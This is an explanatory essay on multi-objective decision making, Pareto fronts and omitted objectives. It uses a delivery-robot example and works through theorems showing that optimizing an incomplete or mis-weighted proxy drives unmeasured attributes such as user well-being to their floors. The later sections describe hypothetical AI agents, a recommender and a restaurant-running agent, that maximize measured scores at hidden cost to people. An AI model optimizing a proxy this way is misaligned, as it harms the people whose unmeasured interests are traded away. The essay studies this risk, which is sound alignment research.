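# Unmeasured dimensions and the choice of axes for an outcome space

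## Choosing from a map of attainable outcomes

Most practical decisions involve several conflicting aims. A reservoir manager wants electricity from the turbines, water for farms in the dry months and a low risk of floods, but storing water for the farms leaves less room to absorb a flood. Multi-objective decision making, a field shared by decision analysis and computer science, studies such problems. One of its standard procedures is to work out which combinations of results are possible, lay them out like a map, and let people pick the combination they prefer. In artificial intelligence, by contrast, a designer usually combines all the aims into one number beforehand, and the agent (any program or robot that acts toward a goal) makes that number as high as it can.

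To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose a depot has seven plans for a delivery robot's working day and has scored each plan on two criteria.

| Plan | Parcels delivered per day | Energy saved per day (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 |
| B | 90 | 35 |
| C | 90 | 35 |
| D | 80 | 50 |
| E | 88 | 33 |
| F | 78 | 48 |
| G | 70 | 30 |

An *outcome vector* is a list of numbers that describes how a plan turns out, one for each thing that matters. If only parcels and energy matter to the depot, the outcome vector of plan A is (100, 20). Each position in the list is an *axis*. By convention more is better on every axis, so the last column counts euros saved rather than euros spent. The *attainable set*, or feasible region, contains every outcome vector that some available plan can produce. Here it has six members, because plans B and C produce the same vector. No plan delivers 110 parcels and saves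 60 euros, so (110, 60) lies outside the set.

One plan *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. If fᵢ(p) is the score of plan p on axis i, then p dominates q when fᵢ(p) ≥ fᵢ(q) for every i and fⱼ(p) > fⱼ(q) for some j. B delivers two more parcels than E and saves two euros more, so B dominates E. Neither A nor D dominates the other, because A delivers 20 more parcels and D saves 30 euros more. A plan is *efficient*, or Pareto-efficient, when no available plan dominates it. The *front* is the set of all efficient plans.

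Of the seven plans, A, B, C and D pass this test. They are called the *measured front* because the test uses only the measured axes. B and C tie on both axes, so neither eliminates the other. E loses to B and C, F loses to D, and G is worse on both axes than every plan except A. A manager with this table would probably cross out E, F and G as mistakes, seeing no reason to deliver 78 parcels and save 48 euros when another plan delivers 80 and saves 50.

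The scores are averages over many days, which suit some purposes better than others. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early arrivals make up for late ones, and the average journey time is a fair score. But if the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter has to judge each journey separately.

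### One number, fixed in advance

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the *reward*. The reward is scalar, meaning that it is a single number rather than a list. Hayes and colleagues describe how designers usually arrive at one. For the reservoir, designers might set a large penalty for a flood, a bonus for power output and another penalty for each period in which the farms run short of water. They then run the agent, change the figures if they dislike the result, and repeat until its behaviour seems acceptable.

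For the courier, the same approach means putting a price on a parcel. If each parcel counts for *w* euros of saved energy, a plan's score is *w* × parcels + euros saved. Plan A scores highest when *w* is above 1.5, plan D scores highest when it is below 1.5, and all four plans on the front tie at 170 when it is exactly 1.5. So a designer who raises *w* from 1.4 to 1.6 moves the robot from 80 parcels a day to 100 and gives up 30 euros of savings, skipping the two plans in between. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of jump among the general weaknesses of weighted sums.

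No value of *w* singles out B or C, because their point lies exactly on the straight line between A and D. A manager who has to deliver at least 85 parcels, and then wants to save as much energy as possible, should choose B or C but cannot express that preference as a price per parcel. The problem is worse where a front curves inward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no set of weights favours the plans in the hollow.

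Their paper replies to David Silver and colleagues, who had argued that maximising a scalar reward is enough to produce intelligence and all the abilities that go with it. Silver's group recognised that agents can have several aims, and held that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of them. That is true, and Hayes and colleagues accept that conventional methods are enough for someone whose preferences really are a weighted sum and who knows the weights. But people seldom know the weights. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports that tuning as few as four of them was surprisingly difficult in earlier experiments, even in very small simulated worlds.

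Much of the training of language models also relies on a single score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model on people's ratings to predict what they like, then train the language model to score well with it. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *One Model for All* that this commits every user to one average preference, which the developer chose. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) find in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* that training for language models that use tools such as search engines mostly rewards a correct final answer and often ignores how many tool calls the model made.

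### Seeing the possibilities first

The idea of showing people the whole attainable set goes back at least to Soviet research of the 1960s. Lotov, Bushenkov and Kamenev (2001), in *Feasible Goals Method*, credit Nikita Moiseev and Germogen Pospelov, who insisted that planners needed to see the full range of feasible goals. Without seeing that range, people may aim for something impossible or settle for less than they could have had.

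The book's first chapter, *Introduction of the Feasible Goals Method*, uses the example of a farming region whose river runs through a lake. Farmers want grain, the recreation business wants a high lake and the townspeople want clean water, but the irrigation and fertiliser that raise the harvest also lower the lake and pollute it. The computer draws the front for all three interests. A user clicks on a point, and the computer returns a plan that produces it, including the area under each farming technology and how much water the dam should release. The largest possible harvest leaves the lake at its lowest level, with 13.8 milligrams of added pollutant per litre. A more balanced point gives 77% of that harvest, 6.9 milligrams of added pollutant per litre, and a lake 44% of the way from its lowest level to its highest.

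The picture also shows how much of one outcome the region must give up to get more of another. If the region tolerates no added pollution, the last small gain in grain means giving up about 30 percentage points of lake level. A farmer and a hotel owner can both see this trade-off, even if they disagree about whether the grain is worth it.

One recent public example is the Colorado River, where the United States government has been working out new rules for its reservoirs. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), an environmental impact statement, describes a web tool that the agency kept open from December 2023 to March 2026. Anyone could use it to design and test strategies for running the system, and the document refers to more than 500 of them. According to the agency's project page, users could compare the trade-offs between strategies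 for Lake Powell and Lake Mead and see how each performed across a wide range of possible futures.

Companies have begun to work this way too. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps decide which pictures people see on the home page of Pinterest, an image-sharing site. For each visit, it predicts how different settings of the ranking formula would affect whether the user saves a picture and whether the user sees pictures related to another one. A single dial shifts the emphasis between these two outcomes. Turning it through its range yields a family of policies, or rules for acting, and decision makers pick one from the resulting front without retraining the model. Each policy still maximises a weighted sum, but decision makers now set the weight themselves and can see the trade-offs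 when they do. Under the old process, a change often took weeks or months, and they had no clear view of those trade-offs.

Hayes and colleagues and Vamplew and colleagues both make this transfer of the decision central to their case for the map. An engineer who writes a scalar reward for a reservoir has to guess both what the government wants and what behaviour the reward will produce. Vamplew and colleagues add that the engineers of a self-driving car are most likely not ethicists or legal experts, and may not be responsible for putting it on the road. They propose explaining the available trade-offs to the people who are responsible and letting those people choose.

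Separate scores also make it easier to find out afterwards what went wrong. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that smashes a vase. If the robot uses a single score, its owner can learn little more than that swerving would have lowered the expected reward by 3.451. If it keeps separate scores for property and for the family dog, the owner can learn that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then question whether the robot overestimated that risk, or whether a bump would have bothered the dog much.

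There is some evidence that tuning a single score can miss better policies. Hayes and colleagues point to two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study used a scalar reward and got acceptable results, but the second tried several ways of combining the two aims and found some policies that beat those of the first. This comparison covers only one machine, so it doesn't show how much designers usually lose by tuning a single score. Hayes and colleagues also warn that a map of the full front is typically too large and can take a prohibitive amount of computation, so they advise designers to narrow it with whatever they already know about the users' preferences.

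### Regions of acceptable outcomes

People choosing from a map can pick a region instead of a single point, and the region can include outcomes off the front. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent an *aspiration set*, a bounded, convex region of outcomes that the user would accept. Convex means that if two outcomes are acceptable, so is everything on the straight line between them. The agent must bring its expected totals inside the region, which is possible whenever the region overlaps the attainable set. In one example, the agent shops for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, at no more than one euro apiece. It keeps track of oranges, apples and cost, but gains nothing from an eleventh orange.

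For the courier, the depot might accept anything from 75 to 95 parcels and from 30 to 55 euros. B, C, D, E and F all fall inside that region. Since the totals are averages, the robot can also mix plans. If it tossed a coin each morning to choose between A and D, it would average 90 parcels and 35 euros, the same as B. SatisfIA, a research project on agents of this kind, regards the wider choice of plans as the main attraction. A maximising goal typically leaves one plan, or a few that are nearly equivalent, while an aspiration usually leaves a great many. The agent can then favour plans that look safer on general grounds, such as those that change little in its surroundings.

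On the two scores in the courier's table, however, nobody has a reason to want E or F. B beats E outright, D beats F, and the scores give no reason to prefer either B or C to the other. Any such reason would have to come from something outside the table. Lotov and colleagues state that their method assumes the conflicting interests "can be identified", and somebody had to identify three interests for the lake and two counts for Pinterest before a computer could draw anything.

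That step can go wrong in ways the front doesn't show. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls city traffic and treats pollution as one objective. The air around a school is relatively bad, but people discover this only when they look at where the pollution ends up. Mone and colleagues built a submarine game with two scores, treasure and travel time, in which neighbouring plans on the front can send the vessel in opposite directions. In a real deployment, one of those directions might lead into another country's waters. In both examples, people can have accurate scores and understand every trade-off, yet still miss consequences that nobody scored.

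## What the map hides when an axis is missing

Nobody at the depot scored how the delivery robot affects other people, although it shares the pavement with pedestrians and drives past bedroom windows. Suppose someone measures two more things about each plan: how much room the robot leaves when it passes a pedestrian, in metres, and how quiet the day is for residents, from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Parcels | Energy saved (euros) | Clearance from pedestrians (m) | Quiet for residents (0–10) |
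|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 0.3 | 2 |
| B | 90 | 35 | 0.4 | 3 |
| C | 90 | 35 | 0.9 | 3 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 0.3 | 4 |
| E | 88 | 33 | 1.5 | 8 |
| F | 78 | 48 | 1.4 | 3 |
| G | 70 | 30 | 2.0 | 9 |

The manager who crossed out E, F and G had scores for parcels and energy (the *measured axes*) but not for clearance and quiet (the *omitted axes*), which also matter.

The full outcome vector of plan E is (88, 33, 1.5, 8), but the manager saw only (88, 33). Mathematicians call this shortening a *projection*. A shadow, for example, keeps an object's height and width but not its depth, so a ball and a disc can cast the same shadow. Let f(p) be the list of measured scores of plan p and g(p) the list of omitted ones. The projection turns (f(p), g(p)) into f(p). The *fibre* over a point y on the map is the set of all plans p with f(p) = y. The fibre over (90, 35) contains B and C, and every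 other point on the courier's map has a fibre of one plan.

Larger problems have larger fibres, the sets of plans that share a point on the map. *The Effects of Adding Objectives to an Optimisation Problem* (Fliege, 2006) considers linear problems in which the planner can vary every decision independently, at least a little. In these problems, each plan can have its own point only if there are at least as many scores as decisions. A planner who sets the sizes of forty fields and scores three results will therefore find many plans behind every point in the interior of the map. A point on the edge, where the front lies, may still belong to a single plan.

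Analysts have paid little attention to these ties. Willis and Petraglia (1987), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, report that Quirino Paris searched the applied literature in 1981 for a study that stated whether its best plan was the only one, and found none. Paris had reason to expect ties, because under strong competition similar firms with the same technology can earn the same profit from quite different mixes of products.

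### What the manager cannot see

B and C are the same point on the map, even though the robot passes people at 40 centimetres under B and at 90 under C. Software can make this worse by discarding one of the two policies. Hayes and colleagues note that someone who wants the front needs to keep only one policy for each list of scores. That saves computation and does no harm if the scores are complete. Here, the scores leave out passing distance, so the software could keep either policy. If it keeps B, the robot passes pedestrians half a metre closer than it would under C, with no benefit to the depot.

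Good plans can also look like mistakes. Compared with C, plan E gives up 2 parcels and 2 euros a day, but pedestrians get another 0.6 metres and residents get 5 more points of quiet. Many managers would accept that trade, but they can't see it with only two axes. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2024) gives a similar example with cars. A buyer who cares about price and top speed can rule out a Lincoln limousine that costs 60,000 euros and reaches 130 km/h, because a BMW costs 50,000 and reaches 210. But the Lincoln is eight metres long and the BMW three and a half, so a buyer who also wants a big car has to reconsider.

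Now suppose the depot already runs plan E and hires a consultant to improve it. The consultant proposes B, which beats E on both measured scores but reduces pedestrian clearance by 1.1 metres and residents' quiet by 5 points. Neither loss shows up in the measured scores, so B looks like an improvement with no downside. Moving from F to D also raises both scores and reduces clearance by 1.1 metres, but it makes the street slightly quieter. Some improvements have no hidden losses, but the consultant can't identify them from the measured scores.

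*The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (2019) includes a small experiment on such hidden losses, using an artificial test problem with six objectives. The researchers computed a compromise across all six, then estimated the front for each pair of objectives alone. The best plans on these fronts beat the compromise on the two chosen objectives, but on average they lost more on the other four than they gained. Plans spread evenly along the fronts did worse, with smaller gains and larger losses. The experiment shows that optimizing only the "important" objectives can do more harm than good, though the size of the effect may not carry over from this one toy problem to real ones.

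### What a new axis adds and removes

Suppose the manager adds clearance to the map. A plan that is efficient on the measured axes, and ties with no other plan on them, will stay efficient. The proof is short:

- Let p be such a plan, and suppose that some plan q dominates it on the longer list of axes.
- Then q is at least as good as p on every measured axis.
- Since q does not tie with p on those axes, q must be strictly better on at least one of them.
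- But then q already dominated p on the measured axes, which contradicts the assumption that p was efficient there.

Nothing in the proof depends on what the new axis measures, and it works equally well for ten new axes.

Emmerich and Deutz state that efficient solutions stay efficient when objectives are added, but they omit the condition about ties. Chen, Li and Yao (2016) do the same in *Dynamic Multi-Objectives Optimization with a Changing Number of Objectives*. Plan B is a counterexample. It is efficient on parcels and energy, but C matches it on both and leaves more clearance, so B drops out when clearance is added. Fliege proves that an efficient plan drops out only if some plan that ties with it does better on the new axis. The point (90, 35) is still on the map because C produces it too.

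A dominated plan becomes efficient if, on the new axis, it beats every plan that dominated it and no plan tied with it on the old axes does better. E has more clearance than B and C, F has more than D, and G has the most. So with clearance added, every plan but B is efficient. If the manager had added quiet instead, D would still dominate F, because D is also quieter, and B and C would still be tied. Which plans are considered therefore depends on which axis someone thinks to add.

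Adding a score can eliminate far more tied plans than in the courier's case. Fliege describes a solid cylinder in which every point is a plan and two scores depend only on the compass direction from the central axis. On those scores, a quarter of the cylinder is efficient. After adding a third score that favours low points, only the bottom face of that quarter remains efficient.

More often, though, extra axes make it harder to rule anything out. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) calculated how often one of two random plans dominates the other. If the m axes are independent and ties are negligible, the chance is 1/2^(m−1), which is one in two for two axes and one in 64 for seven. They also counted efficient plans in randomly generated test problems. Fewer than 5% of plans were efficient with two objectives, about half with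 seven, and more than 99% with twenty. Real objectives often rise and fall together, which makes dominance more common than this. Still, Hayes and colleagues mention an analysis of a single tank purchase that considers some seventeen objectives, and with that many, the front may exclude hardly any tanks.

Some axes are safe to leave off. *A Computational Approach to Essential and Nonessential Objective Functions* (2007) calls an objective *nonessential* if dropping it leaves the set of efficient plans unchanged. In a linear problem, an objective is nonessential if it is a weighted sum of the others with no negative weights. Suppose the depot also tracked profit, calculated as 2 euros per parcel plus the energy saved. Any plan that did at least as well as another on both parcels and energy would also do at least as well on profit, so the depot could drop the profit column without changing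 the front.

Whether an objective is nonessential can also depend on which plans are available, as *Low-Rank Multi-Objective Linear Programming* (2025) illustrates. If the depot had only plans A, B and D, adding clearance would not change the front, since all three are already efficient and no two tie. If plan E were also available, leaving out clearance would exclude E from the front.

Adding an axis can also change which option people choose, even if it leaves the front unchanged. A manager torn between A and B might settle on B after learning that it gives pedestrians ten more centimetres. *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction* (Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Allmendinger, 2022) cites work by Costa and Oliveira on objectives that a statistical test marks as redundant. Some of these still contain information about trade-offs that people would lose if the objectives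 were dropped.

### Other ways to choose badly from a map

People can also choose badly when every axis is on the map. A manager may see the clearance column but not know how many parcels a metre is worth. The map eases this problem of unknown weights by showing the trade-offs before anyone has to set the weights. It can't do the same for an omitted axis. Without the clearance column, B beats E at any positive price per parcel, so thinking longer about parcels and euros would not give the manager a reason to keep E.

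An axis measured through a stand-in can get too much attention, whereas an omitted axis gets none. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* describes an experiment in which people judged ways of controlling pollution twice, once by cost and the resulting illness, and once by cost and the level of emissions, an indirect measure of illness. Nearly everyone gave emissions more weight than expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, would prescribe. In a simulated policy decision, this bias led to substantially worse choices.

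Finally, the scores themselves may be uncertain, which is a different problem from a missing axis. If the depot has tried plan A for only ten days, its average of 100 parcels could be well off, and more days will correct it. But even a thousand days of parcel counts would not measure clearance. The distinction blurs for the commuter who pays a fine for every late arrival, because the spread of journey times then matters in its own right, and a map of average times alone omits that axis.

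### From a missing axis to an unseen loss

The worry about incomplete maps can now take the form of an argument:

1. The map reports only the measured axes.
2. Selection favours plans on the measured front.
3. Omitted axes compete with measured ones for time, money or other resources.
4. Whoever chooses sees only the map.
5. Therefore, the choice trades omitted axes away unseen.

Premise 1 is true by definition. Competition for resources (premise 3) is plausible for the courier, since steering around people takes time. But it doesn't hold everywhere, because a slower robot might save energy and make less noise. The remaining two claims are about how people choose.

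Software that chooses by maximising the measured scores favours the front because its designers built it that way. People are less predictable. Shavarani and colleagues call an objective *hidden* if the person choosing cares about it but the algorithm isn't currently optimising it. Someone with a hidden objective may prefer a dominated plan to an efficient one, which looks irrational if judged by the measured scores alone. An algorithm that learns from such choices can infer the wrong preferences. Their example is a program that plans school meals by cost, nutrition and variety. A person may like a menu that the program ranks poorly, or dislike one that it ranks well, without being able to explain why.

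One of the oldest cases also involves food. In 1945 the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest diet that would provide nine nutrients, choosing from 77 foods. His answer was wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. Willis and Petraglia find it hard to imagine even thrifty people living on this for long. People care about taste and variety, so they spend more than the minimum and their diets fall below the front. Willis and Petraglia add that if a school or a prison served too monotonous a menu, people would throw much of the food away and miss some of the nutrients the planners had counted on. Leaving out taste and variety would then worsen results on the measured axes too, and someone would eventually notice.

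Farming provides weaker evidence. Models that chose crops by profit generally predicted that regions would specialise much more than they did. Farmers may have cared about things the models left out, but Willis and Petraglia point out that the standard method returns a plan with few activities even when more varied plans are just as profitable. If the farmers had such plans available, they may have been on the front and chosen other plans from the same fibre.

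People can choose a plan from below the front only if they know about it, so the manager's good judgement is of little use once the software has deleted E. Zechman and Ranjithan (2003) warn in *Are the "Best" Solutions to a Real Optimization Problem Always Found in the Noninferior Set?* that when a model leaves out some objectives, its efficient set may not contain the best solution to the real problem. So premise 2 is fairly secure when people pick from a finished front, but much less so when they can propose their own plans or ask to see plans from below the front.

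Premise 4, that the chooser sees only the map, is too strong. The planners of the farming region could click on a point and see how much water the dam would release. People can also watch a plan in operation. Shavarani and colleagues note that engineers may optimise a robot for speed and accuracy, but that a person ultimately decides which behaviour is better by watching the robot work. A manager who followed the courier for an afternoon under plan B would probably notice that it passes only 40 centimetres from people.

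The manager would be less likely to notice the noise in somebody's bedroom at six in the morning. People also overlook things that matter to them personally. In the three studies in *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), people asked to list their objectives for important decisions left out nearly half of those they later recognised as relevant. This suggests that a manager could watch the robot without thinking about clearance, but also that seeing the right thing might bring it to mind.

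Another difficulty is that inspection usually comes after selection. Suppose the manager watches plan B, dislikes how little room it leaves pedestrians, and goes back to the front for something better. A and D leave even less room. C leaves 90 centimetres, if the software kept it. The three plans that leave more than a metre are no longer on the list. The manager now knows that something is wrong with the map, but still has to find the plans that would correct it.

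In *Consequences of Missing Objectives in Applications of Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Kusumastuti and John (2024) rebuilt real decision analyses from fields such as energy planning, conservation and disaster management, using only some of the original objectives. They then compared the top choice, the ranking and the loss of value. The damage from leaving out objectives varied widely, depending mainly on how the objectives correlated, how far apart and how competitive the alternatives were, and how unequal the weights were.

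The courier example shows how much the weights can matter. If a parcel is worth 1.50 euros and quiet is ignored, A, B, C and D all score 170 and E scores 165 before clearance is counted. If a metre of clearance is worth 5 euros a day, C is the best plan, and even the worst choice from the measured front loses only 3 euros a day. If a metre is worth 20 euros a day, E is the best plan with a score of 195. C then scores 188, and A and D score 176, so choosing from the measured front loses between 7 and 19 euros a day.

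## When pressure on measured axes drives the others down

How much the depot loses by ignoring clearance and quiet depends on which seven plans are in the table. Plan C is on the measured front and still leaves pedestrians 90 centimetres, because the table has no plan that gives up some of that room to deliver more parcels. A real robot has far more than seven possible plans. Its operators can adjust its speed, route and passing distance in small steps, and each adjustment is another chance to sacrifice something unmeasured for something measured.

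Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens when such trades are always available. In their model, a person wants the world improved and a robot can change it, but the person can describe only some of what matters. The model has five parts:

- A *state* of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that the person cares about. The attributes are the axes of an outcome vector.
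- The person's *utility* U(s) measures how good the state is overall. It is continuous and goes up whenever any attribute goes up.
- A *resource constraint* C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states are possible. C is continuous and also goes up with every attribute, so every good thing uses some of a common budget.
- Each attribute i has a *floor* bᵢ, the lowest value it can take.
- The robot receives a *proxy*, a simplified score that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and goes up with each of those.

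Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only three things about the robot's route: it changes the state gradually, stays within the constraint, and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, calls a score of this kind a *subset proxy*. Other proxies cover everything that matters but combine it too simply, or track something merely correlated with the goal. The person in the model doesn't need to be able to write U down. If they could, they would give the robot U instead of a proxy.

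### Why omitted attributes end at their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 concerns a robot whose changes settle on some final state s\*. In that state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. The proof supposes the opposite and finds a contradiction:

1. Suppose that an omitted attribute k is above its floor at s\*.
2. Lower it by a small amount ε. The proxy ignores k, so the score stays the same. But C goes down, which frees some of the budget.
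3. Spend the freed budget on a measured attribute j, raising it by a small amount δ. Because C is continuous, a small enough δ keeps the state possible.
4. The score is now higher than it was at s\*. So s\* did not maximise the proxy, and the robot would not have settled there.

The proof holds even if the robot is neither hostile nor careless, but it requires C to increase with every attribute. This requirement is a strict form of the earlier premise that omitted axes compete with measured ones for resources, because in this model they always compete.

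Theorem 1 does not by itself show that anyone is worse off. Neth gives an example with two attributes, x and y, where x + y can be at most 5, utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. If neither attribute can fall below 0, the robot ends at (0, 5). That is also the best state for the person, because x and y share the same limit and a unit of y adds twice as much utility as a unit of x.

### From a single score to a whole front

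Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give their robot one score to maximise. In their model, computing the whole measured front and letting a person choose from it wouldn't avoid the problem either. Their paper doesn't extend the result to fronts, but doing so needs only a small change to the proof.

Every state that is efficient on the measured axes has all its omitted attributes at their floors. If a state s has some omitted attribute k above its floor, we can lower k slightly and use the freed budget to raise a measured attribute j. The new state equals s on every other measured axis and exceeds it on j, so it dominates s on the measured axes, and s is not efficient.

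The argument doesn't use a score, so the conclusion holds whatever weights or preferences the person applies to the front. It also means that each point on the front corresponds to only one state, because the point fixes the measured attributes and the floors fix the rest. The courier's B and C could share a point and differ by half a metre of clearance, but here no other plan at the same point on the front can be better on the unmeasured attributes.

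Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommender system, the software that decides which posts or videos people see. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. The designers score only revenue and engagement, because community well-being is extremely hard to measure while revenue is easy.

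With all four floors at 0, the numbers are easy to work out:

| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Starting state | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| Best point on the measured front | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |
| Either end of the measured front (revenue end shown) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Every point on the measured front is worth between 10 and 14.14. A manager could know exactly how much revenue is lost for each gain in engagement everywhere along the front, choose the best point, and still end up almost 4 worse off than at the start.

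Now suppose the manager stays below the front and asks only for 5 on revenue and 5 on engagement. That uses 50 of the 100 units in the budget. The 50 units of slack are enough for 5 on diversity and 5 on well-being, which gives the best possible total of 20. But a state with zero on both omitted axes meets the request equally well with a total of 10, and so do states with totals in between. The slack makes a good outcome possible, but the robot has no reason to choose it when only revenue and engagement are measured.

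The route to the front matters as well. Suppose the robot raises revenue and engagement together, and cuts diversity and well-being equally, and only when the budget forces it to:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 19.48 |
| 6.5 | 2.78 | 18.57 |
| 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 |

The first gains don't require lowering the other attributes, because the starting state leaves 18 units of the budget unused. The total drops below its starting value only when revenue and engagement pass about 6.68 each, or 94% of the most they can reach together. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plot of the example has a similar shape, with utility rising, levelling off and then falling quickly. They report an eventual loss whichever two attributes the designers score. But this robot lowers the other attributes only when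 it needs the budget. The model also permits a robot that cuts well-being to nothing at the start, before it needs the budget this frees.

### How bad the outcome can get

In the recommender example, the damage stops when diversity and well-being reach 0. Theorem 2 covers what happens when the floors are lower. It requires that, for every level of utility u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u form a *compact* set, which here means a set that includes its own boundary and doesn't go on forever in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The floors aren't part of this condition.

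Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when omitting attributes from a proxy can lower utility without limit. That is, for any proxy that omits an attribute and any level of utility, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to that level or below if an omitted attribute's minimum possible value is low enough.

One of Neth's examples shows why. (The recommender example doesn't work with negative values, because the square of a negative number grows as the number falls, so C would stop behaving as the model requires.) Suppose people care about happiness x and beauty y, utility is x + y, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The robot's proxy is happiness alone. If beauty has a floor of 0, happiness and total utility both end at about 4.25. If the floor is −10, the robot gives up ten more units of beauty to raise happiness by only 0.07, to 4.32, and total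 utility falls to −5.68.

It makes this trade because the proxy includes the gain but not the loss. Each further unit of happiness uses more of the budget than the last, and each further unit of beauty given up frees less. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture this with *sensitivity*, the utility gained from a little more of an attribute divided by the budget it uses. They show that, under some technical assumptions, the compactness condition holds if the sensitivity of every attribute shrinks towards zero as people get more of it. Diminishing returns of this kind are common, so the condition is less unusual than it sounds.

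Neth nevertheless argues that compactness is the wrong condition, too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee that optimisation does harm with the floors that actually exist. With the floor of beauty at 0, a world that starts at (2, 2) improves slightly, from a total of 4 to 4.25, while a world that starts at (3, 3) falls from 6 to 4.25. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

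The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If no state can be worth less than zero, then every state that satisfies the constraint is worth at least zero. Those states extend downward without limit, since the condition ignores floors on the attributes, so they don't form a compact set. Neth illustrates this by passing x + y through a sigmoid, which maps all numbers into the range between 0 and 1 without changing their order. People would rank the states as before, and the proxy would lead to the same corner, but the condition now fails. This objection seems decisive, because relabelling the utilities changes nothing about the world or what people want from it.

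### Comparing the result with the start

Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state with the highest possible utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Optimising the proxy then misses the best state, because it sends all omitted attributes to their floors. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would.

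The recommender satisfies Actual Balance. If well-being falls from its starting value of 5 to 0, the highest possible total comes from splitting the budget equally among the other three attributes. That gives 5.77 each and a total of 17.32, which is below the starting total of 18.

Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. A recommender that starts at (4, 4, 4, 4), with a total of 16, fails the condition because a state without well-being can reach 17.32. But optimising the proxy also removes diversity. With both gone, the total can't exceed 14.14, so any start with a higher total is better than every point on the measured front. A recommender that starts at (3, 3, 3, 3), with a total of 12, would gain by moving to the best point on the front and lose by moving to either end.

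These comparisons give two measures of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best possible utility minus the utility of the state that the proxy selects. *Actual proxy loss* is the starting utility minus the utility of that state. If the robot maximises the sum of revenue and engagement, the ideal loss is 5.86 and the actual loss from a starting utility of 18 is 3.86. In Neth's example with the start at (2, 2), the ideal loss is 2.40 but the actual loss is −0.25, so the proxy leaves people better off than they started, though less well off than the true goal would have. Neth suggests comparing the ideal loss with the effort of finding and maximising the true utility function, since a proxy can be worth using when that effort is large.

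Actual Balance also requires less from the people involved than compactness does. They must be able to rank states from worse to better, but they don't have to quantify how much better. This suits anyone who prefers a map to a single score because they doubt that their aims can be added up.

Whether Actual Balance holds in a given case is a judgement about how things stand now. Neth defends it with the example of a university department that counts publications. The department might sensibly accept slightly less significant papers in return for more of them, but no number of papers would make up for significance falling to its minimum. The idea is that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, often for reasons that people have forgotten. This is more convincing for an old river system or a busy street than for a place where things are already going badly. The conclusion also concerns the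 long run, and neither Neth nor Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can say how soon the decline begins without assuming more about how the robot proceeds.

### When nothing is missing except the exchange rates

Even a complete list of attributes would not be enough for a robot that maximises one score. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies *tradeoff proxies*, which increase with every attribute people care about but may trade one for another at rates people would reject.

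Their main result on these proxies assumes that the set of possible states is bounded. For any level of human value η below the maximum, some tradeoff proxy brings expected human value down to η or below, as optimisation becomes unlimited, if and only if some efficient state is worth no more than η. The proof uses the fact that any efficient state can be the unique maximum of some increasing score, so a bad efficient state can be the best outcome under a proxy that omits nothing.

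In the recommender, the state (10, 0, 0, 0) is efficient on all four axes because no other state has as much revenue. Optimizing a score that gives revenue a thousand times the weight of each other attribute leads to a state very close to it, with a total of 10.03. Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a restaurant and has accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction. Its score increases with both, but the agent may still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

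This result shows that such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. A proxy can drive human value to the lowest possible level only if at least one state neither dominates any other nor is dominated by one, a condition they consider possible but unnatural.

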